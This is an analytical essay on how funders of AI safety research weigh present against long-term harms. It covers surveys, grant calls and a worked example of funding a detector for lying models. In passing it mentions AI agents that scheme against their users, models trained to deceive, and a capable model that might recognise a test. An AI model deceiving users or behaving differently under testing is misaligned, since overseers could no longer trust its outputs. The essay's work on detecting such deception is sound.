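These experts are probably more worried than most people who work on AI. Only 20 per cent of those invited directly or nominated by colleagues completed the survey, and others volunteered. Respondents gave estimates only for risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. People who have chosen to study a danger are likely to rate it highly. About 79 per cent of respondents came from Europe or North America.

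Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk or at what cost, so even with a perfect sample, a funder could not decide what to pay for from their results alone. Suppose one danger has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and no known research would change that, while another has a 5 per cent chance and a $10 million project could halve it. An expert who worried more about the first danger could still choose to fund the project on the second.

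The falls in the table are a poor guide to where money would help. The survey did not specify the measures, so different experts may have imagined different ones, and a risk that starts higher has more room to fall. When asked who should deal with the risks, the experts mostly chose the developers of general-purpose AI and governments, regulators and standards bodies, but philanthropists were not among the options.

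### What people disagree about

If the two camps simply valued different things, more research would do little to settle how to divide the money. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in 493 episodes of AI researcher Lex Fridman's podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into claims about present facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and identified where each pair disagreed.

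About two-thirds of the basic disagreements were about causes and forecasts, although these made up only about 39 per cent of the claims. Another 11 per cent of the disagreements were about values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and Yampolskiy does not.

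The results requirement also depends on how much evidence a funder should demand before paying. Koçak and colleagues have no category for this question, though it sometimes appears within their other categories. For example, LeCun argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy replies that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance. The researchers class this as a disagreement about facts, but it is at least partly about whether past experience counts as evidence about a new kind of danger. Two people could agree on the history of technology and still disagree about that.

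The guests on one podcast are also a narrow group, and the study covers only what they said. The researchers tried to fill in unstated assumptions, but someone's reasons for funding a project may be quite different from those they give in an interview.

Safety researchers also disagree about evidence. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024, about the field's future and its mistakes. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, and four of the interviewees complained that its research had been too theoretical. Evan Hubinger, one of the interviewees, defended the older work on the grounds that there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but he now thought the best work was all empirical. Critics who want research to have feedback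 would agree with much of what the interviewees said.

Eight of the 17 interviewees thought the AI safety field was too insular, and two of those said it had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics. Another view came from interviewee Adam Gleave, who argued that people in the two fields often want the same things, such as independent audits. He added that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is a good test of methods for aligning it. One grant for such work could pay for research on both a present harm and a future one, without requiring success on the first before funding the second.

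The interviewer chose people partly for their seniority and varied opinions, and partly because they were easy to reach. All of them took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available to defend its mathematics. The counts include only people who raised a point unprompted, so the other 15 may not have approved of how the field had treated AI ethics.

### Asking people to divide the money

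None of these surveys asked people to divide a budget between present and long-term harms. *Big Picture AI Safety* asked interviewees which research would most reduce existential risk, and they favoured interpretability, tests of models' behaviour and governance research. That question excluded research on wrongful arrests. *Expert Survey* (2025) was meant to guide philanthropists and government agencies, but it asked which technical research would most reduce the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion. Most individual cases of discrimination would fall below both thresholds, however many cases there were.

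Polls of the public have asked about priorities without making people choose between present and long-term concerns. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. About 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The statement does not mention present harms from AI, so a person could agree with it and still want all available funding to go to people in Robert Williams's position.

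A better survey would give people an imaginary $100 million and ask them to divide it among specific projects, such as audits of hiring software, filters for weapons requests and theoretical work on alignment. It should tell half of them how much each kind of work already receives. Someone who fears extinction most might still choose the audits after learning that long-term safety has far more money. Researchers could also show some participants Hoes and Gilardi's headlines first, to find out whether reading about extinction changes how they divide the money as well as how they feel. Grantmakers would be the most useful people to ask, since they have real budgets and researchers could compare their answers with their later grants.

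## What funders ask for in practice

Nobody has yet given that survey to grantmakers, but they do publish what applicants need to show. Coefficient Giving has issued two open calls. The first, *Request for Proposals* (2025), was issued under its former name, Open Philanthropy, and offered $50,000 to $5 million for technical research. The second, Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026 for people who want to start new organisations, and its terms are in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* contains the rules for Britain's Alignment Project.

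Industry has its own programmes. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, manages the AI Safety Fund, whose *RFP* (2024) covers research on AI agents. Thinking Machines, an AI company that lets anyone download its models, offers up to $50,000 in computing credits under the criteria in its *Safety Research Grants*. Of these five calls, only Project Tailwind was still open in November 2026.

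| Call | Past results | Path to use | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Newcomers welcome | A link to dangers from future AI, if staff ask for one | A timeline, from applicants who pass the first step |
| Project Tailwind | A track record | An account of how the work would reduce catastrophic risk | None listed, but founders can ask for more money once the work is going well |
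| Alignment Project | Applicants without any are less likely to win | A plan for getting findings to people who can use them | Reports on milestones before each monthly payment |
| AI Safety Fund, 2024 | Expected, with exceptions for very promising projects | Practical use on the most advanced current models | A clear timeline with defined milestones |
| Thinking Machines, 2026 | CVs | A method that others can easily reproduce and apply | Check-ins over up to six months |

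None of the five calls makes funding for long-term work conditional on reducing present harm. Project Tailwind comes close to the reverse, because Coefficient automatically filters out proposals that are not directly about catastrophic risks from AI. A record of reducing wrongful arrests would not qualify an organisation. Open Philanthropy wanted some of the techniques it funded to reduce risks "before those risks emerge in real-world deployments". The UK AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that it would consider both immediate impact and longer-term effects and favour neither.

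### What counts as results and as use

The Alignment Project requires applicants to meet all five of its criteria, including a path to impact, but they only have to plan for impact and can finish with a paper, code or a prototype. One of its first 60 grants went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could help control AI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, funded four more projects at $165,000 each for a year, with a possible second year. One of them concerns failures so rare that ordinary testing will never reveal them (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*), so a strict results requirement would rule it out.

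The AI Safety Fund is more demanding, requiring research that applies directly to the most advanced models and considering whether anyone could put the results into practice. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees chosen from more than 100 proposals, including Apollo Research, which was funded to build monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users. Applicants still only have to show that their work could be useful, not that it has already helped anyone.

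A track record usually means research output and influence. The nonprofit FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists its publications, its influence on safety practices at major AI companies, and its events for thousands of researchers and policymakers. FAR.AI does not estimate how much harm it has prevented, but funders still supported it. Funders can also rely on a leader's record when an organisation is new. Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. He is one of the three researchers who proposed debate between AI systems.

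Some funders instead ask whether the work would happen without their grant. The UK AI Security Institute's *AISI Challenge Fund* (2025) was for research that would not otherwise happen. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is a call for foundational work on problems that its staff do not expect the market to solve. This criterion can conflict with a requirement to show results, because an applicant who has already made a commercial product safer may well have a customer willing to pay for more, and would then need a grant least.

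Thinking Machines' call is the only one of the five with a criterion specifically about proxy measures. The company asks how well a proposed test captures the ability it is supposed to measure. But under Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), grantees need the company's written approval before they publish work that uses its materials. The company could therefore block an unflattering result about its own models, and later funders who judge researchers by their publications would not know about it.

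Humanity AI, the group of foundations concerned with AI's present effects, opened a $10 million call in September 2026. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) covers education, work and the arts. Research on controlling future systems falls outside that scope, so the question of whether to fund such research only if it reduces existing harms does not arise. The call seeks projects in which the people most affected, such as workers or students, set the goals. It also invites organisations that have never seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI, and it would be hard to combine that invitation with requiring applicants to have already reduced harm from AI.

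### Public rules that reward practical benefit

Governments have rewarded practical benefit in other sciences for decades. In 1997 the US National Science Foundation began judging proposals on "broader impacts" as well as scientific merit. Applicants could promise to train students, bring more people into science or benefit society, among other things. In a 2009 paper, Melanie Roberts examined summaries of funded projects and found that researchers who promised benefits to society were no more likely to plan to share their results with potential users than those who promised only benefits to science. The summaries are short, so some researchers may have left such plans out, but many seem to have met the criterion by naming a benefit without working out how anyone would get it.

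Until 2020, British research councils required a separate statement of how a project would lead to practical benefits. Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed about 50 academics in Britain and Australia about such statements, and many described exaggerating or making things up. That is too few interviews to show how common this was. Applicants to the Alignment Project could exaggerate in the same way to meet its criterion, although its staff work through the plans with shortlisted applicants, which should catch some of it.

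Britain also rewards benefits that have already happened, through a periodic national assessment of university departments, the nearest public equivalent of a results requirement. Impact outside universities made up 20 per cent of a department's score in 2014 and 25 per cent in 2021, and the scores help determine how much government research money each university gets. In 2014 each department submitted at least two case studies of this impact, and roughly one more for every ten researchers once it had 15. The benefit had to date from 2008 or later, but the research behind it could go back to 1993.

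These rules are much less demanding than a strict precondition. Most researchers in a department don't need to show any impact, because a few colleagues' successes are enough, and research can take up to 20 years to prove useful. A lone applicant or a two-year-old nonprofit has no colleagues or old projects to rely on.

Universities adapted quickly, and many hired staff to help write their case studies. They submitted nearly 7,000 in 2014, and RAND Europe, a research institute, estimated that the impact submissions cost about £55 million. Assessors gave 84 per cent of the impact work one of the top two grades. But departments chose their best examples, so the grades, like histories of successful inventions, do not show how often research is useful. An AI safety funder that asked for each group's best case study would have the same problem.

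### One project under seven rules

The example below shows the effect of each arrangement on a single project, using illustrative sums, pass marks and dates. A new team of four wants $2 million over two years to build a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags answers meant to mislead the user. The researchers will train it on models deliberately taught to lie. They have published one good paper together and have never worked on a product in use.

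| Rule | What the funder judges | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict precondition | A fall in harm from an AI system in use | Before paying anything | The funder, probably relying on a company's data |
| No condition on results | The plan and the people | Before paying anything | The funder's staff |
| Stages | Whether the detector catches planted lies in one small model | After six months and $400,000 | The funder's staff, with the team's own report |
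| Reserved share | Which part of the budget the project belongs to, then how it compares with rivals there | Before paying anything | The funder's staff |
| Prize | Whether a detector reaches a published target | Whenever a team enters | Independent testers |
| Payment after success | Whether the detector proved useful | In about 2031 | A panel that consults companies using it |
| Test on current models | Whether the detector catches kinds of lie the team has never seen | After 12 months and $1 million | An outside laboratory |

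The strict rule would prevent the project from starting unless a company first let the team try some other remedy on its customers. With no condition on results, the team might get approval quickly. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. But two people can overlook the same problem, and a well-connected team may persuade them more easily than an unknown one would.

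### Paying in stages

Funding in stages lets a funder try more teams. If three in ten teams like this one pass the six-month check, the funder spends an average of $400,000 + 0.3 × $1.6 million, or $880,000, on each. A budget of $10 million then covers about 11 teams instead of five. But if the check is so easy that nine in ten pass, the average rises to $1.84 million and the same budget covers about five teams, so the extra paperwork gains the funder almost nothing.

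Milestones are likely to be easy because the people who set them want them met: the team needs the rest of its money, and whoever recommended the grant would rather not have backed a failure. For example, a lie detector can score well in a small model if the planted lies are crude enough. The funder could ask someone who had no part in the original decision to set the milestones. When the UK AI Security Institute chose projects, it similarly kept staff who had helped applicants off the final panel.

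Project Tailwind's funding stages are much larger. Founders can get $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months, then $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation, and more after that. They can apply for the next stage early. Its staff concede that founders will have "limited feedback loops" and that avoiding a catastrophe is nearly impossible to measure. They therefore have to judge something else at each stage, such as whether the team has tested its idea and hired well.

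The Alignment Project funds work in month-long stages. Grantees normally do the work, report on their milestones and then receive the money. If they cannot finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. This is a good way to find out whether people are working, but a month is too short to learn whether a detector works well. Paying afterwards also favours applicants with savings, since a new nonprofit, unlike a university, often can't cover four salaries while it waits. The UK AI Security Institute had already met this problem in its Challenge Fund, where it replaced payment on completion with monthly payments to ease the strain on smaller organisations.

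Very short stages could also bring back the trouble with ordinary science grants, where scientists who fear losing their funding avoid risky ideas.

### Reserving a share for present harms

A funder with $100 million might set aside $30 million for present harms, leaving the detector team to compete for the other $70 million. But chatbots already mislead customers, so the team could also present the same detector as consumer protection and apply for the $30 million. That description would be truthful. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that one project could cover both sycophancy, which ChatGPT's users have already encountered, and deception, which worries people more in future systems. To keep relabeled long-term projects from filling the reserved share, the funder could admit only projects that promise to measure something that happens to people using current systems.

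The opposite problem is a reserve with too few good applications, which leaves staff choosing between weak grants and unspent money. A funder can avoid this by treating the division as a forecast, but a forecast doesn't guarantee any area its share. The Survival and Flourishing Fund split its main 2026 round into three tracks and expected one of them, the Freedom Track, to receive $2 million to $4 million. Manifund reports that this track was recommended $31.22 million, more than twice as much as the Main Track. The fund had not promised to keep to its estimates, and the donors may be pleased with the outcome. But someone who wants present harms to get 30 per cent even in a year when AI control looks more exciting needs the funder to commit to that share.

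### Prizes and payment after success

For a prize, the funder would publish a target and pay $2 million to the first team whose detector meets it. The target might be to catch 80 per cent of the lies told by ten hidden models while flagging no more than 1 per cent of honest answers. The judges don't need to know a team's identity or track record, so in one way a prize is the fairest arrangement for newcomers. But most newcomers could not raise the $2 million needed to do the work.

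The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI laboratories. According to Manifund, the fund will also consider grants to help people prepare such inspections. Inspections suit a prize fairly well because outsiders can establish whether one took place. It is harder to choose the target for a lie-detector prize, because if the hidden test models lie in an unusual way, the funder will have paid for a detector that recognizes only that kind of lying. Prizes also give competing teams a reason to keep useful findings to themselves until somebody wins.

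Funders who pay for research after it succeeds don't need to set a target in advance. A panel in 2031 would ask which detectors companies had adopted and what those detectors had caught, then pay the researchers who built them. Manifund describes a small version of this at the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction. The fund paid $75,000 in 2026 for work already done.

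If a project costs $2 million and has a one in five chance of success, the team must be paid $10 million if it succeeds to break even on average. If it borrows the money at 8 per cent a year and waits five years, it needs almost $15 million. A smaller payment would mostly reach people who could afford to do the work anyway, so it would have little effect on whether that work was done, though it might encourage others later. The panel would also rely on AI companies, since it would have no record to judge if no company chose to install a detector.

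### Testing on current models

Under the remaining arrangement, the funder asks for evidence about the project itself but doesn't wait for harm to decrease. An outside laboratory trains ten models to deceive users in different ways, gives the team six to work with and keeps four hidden. After a year, the laboratory runs the team's detector on all ten, using equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers. If the detector classifies 95 per cent of answers correctly for the six familiar models but only 55 per cent for the other four, where guessing would get 50, it has mostly learned the quirks of its training material, and the funder can withhold the second $1 million.

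Funders already have the pieces of such a test. The AI Safety Fund requires work to apply to advanced current models. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) proposes judging safeguards by how well they withstand kinds of attack excluded from training. The extra cost is the outside laboratory's fee, which might be a tenth of the grant. A funder could spread that cost by running several teams' detectors on the same hidden models, as long as nobody used the models so often that their peculiarities became known.

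Passing the test would still leave a large doubt, because a model that researchers have taught to lie may look different inside from one that has learned to mislead people on its own, and a more capable model might recognise the test. The rule also cannot apply to everyone. The Canadian project on very rare failures might manage a test on simulated data, but a mathematician trying to prove something about future systems may have nothing to test. If the funder required a test from every applicant, some theorists would add a small experiment that had little to do with their question, much as applicants to the National Science Foundation promised benefits they had no plan to deliver.

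This is probably the best arrangement for the detector team, and it combines easily with staged funding. The funder could pay $400,000 at the start, so that four people without savings can begin, and release the rest after the hidden test. The test would measure something the researchers can influence within a year, and people who gain nothing from a pass would judge the result. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a 2026 call for work meant to reduce existential risk, among other things, gives priority to projects with concrete milestones in the next one to three years. A hidden test at 12 months would fit that timeline, and nobody would have to claim that the detector had already protected anyone.
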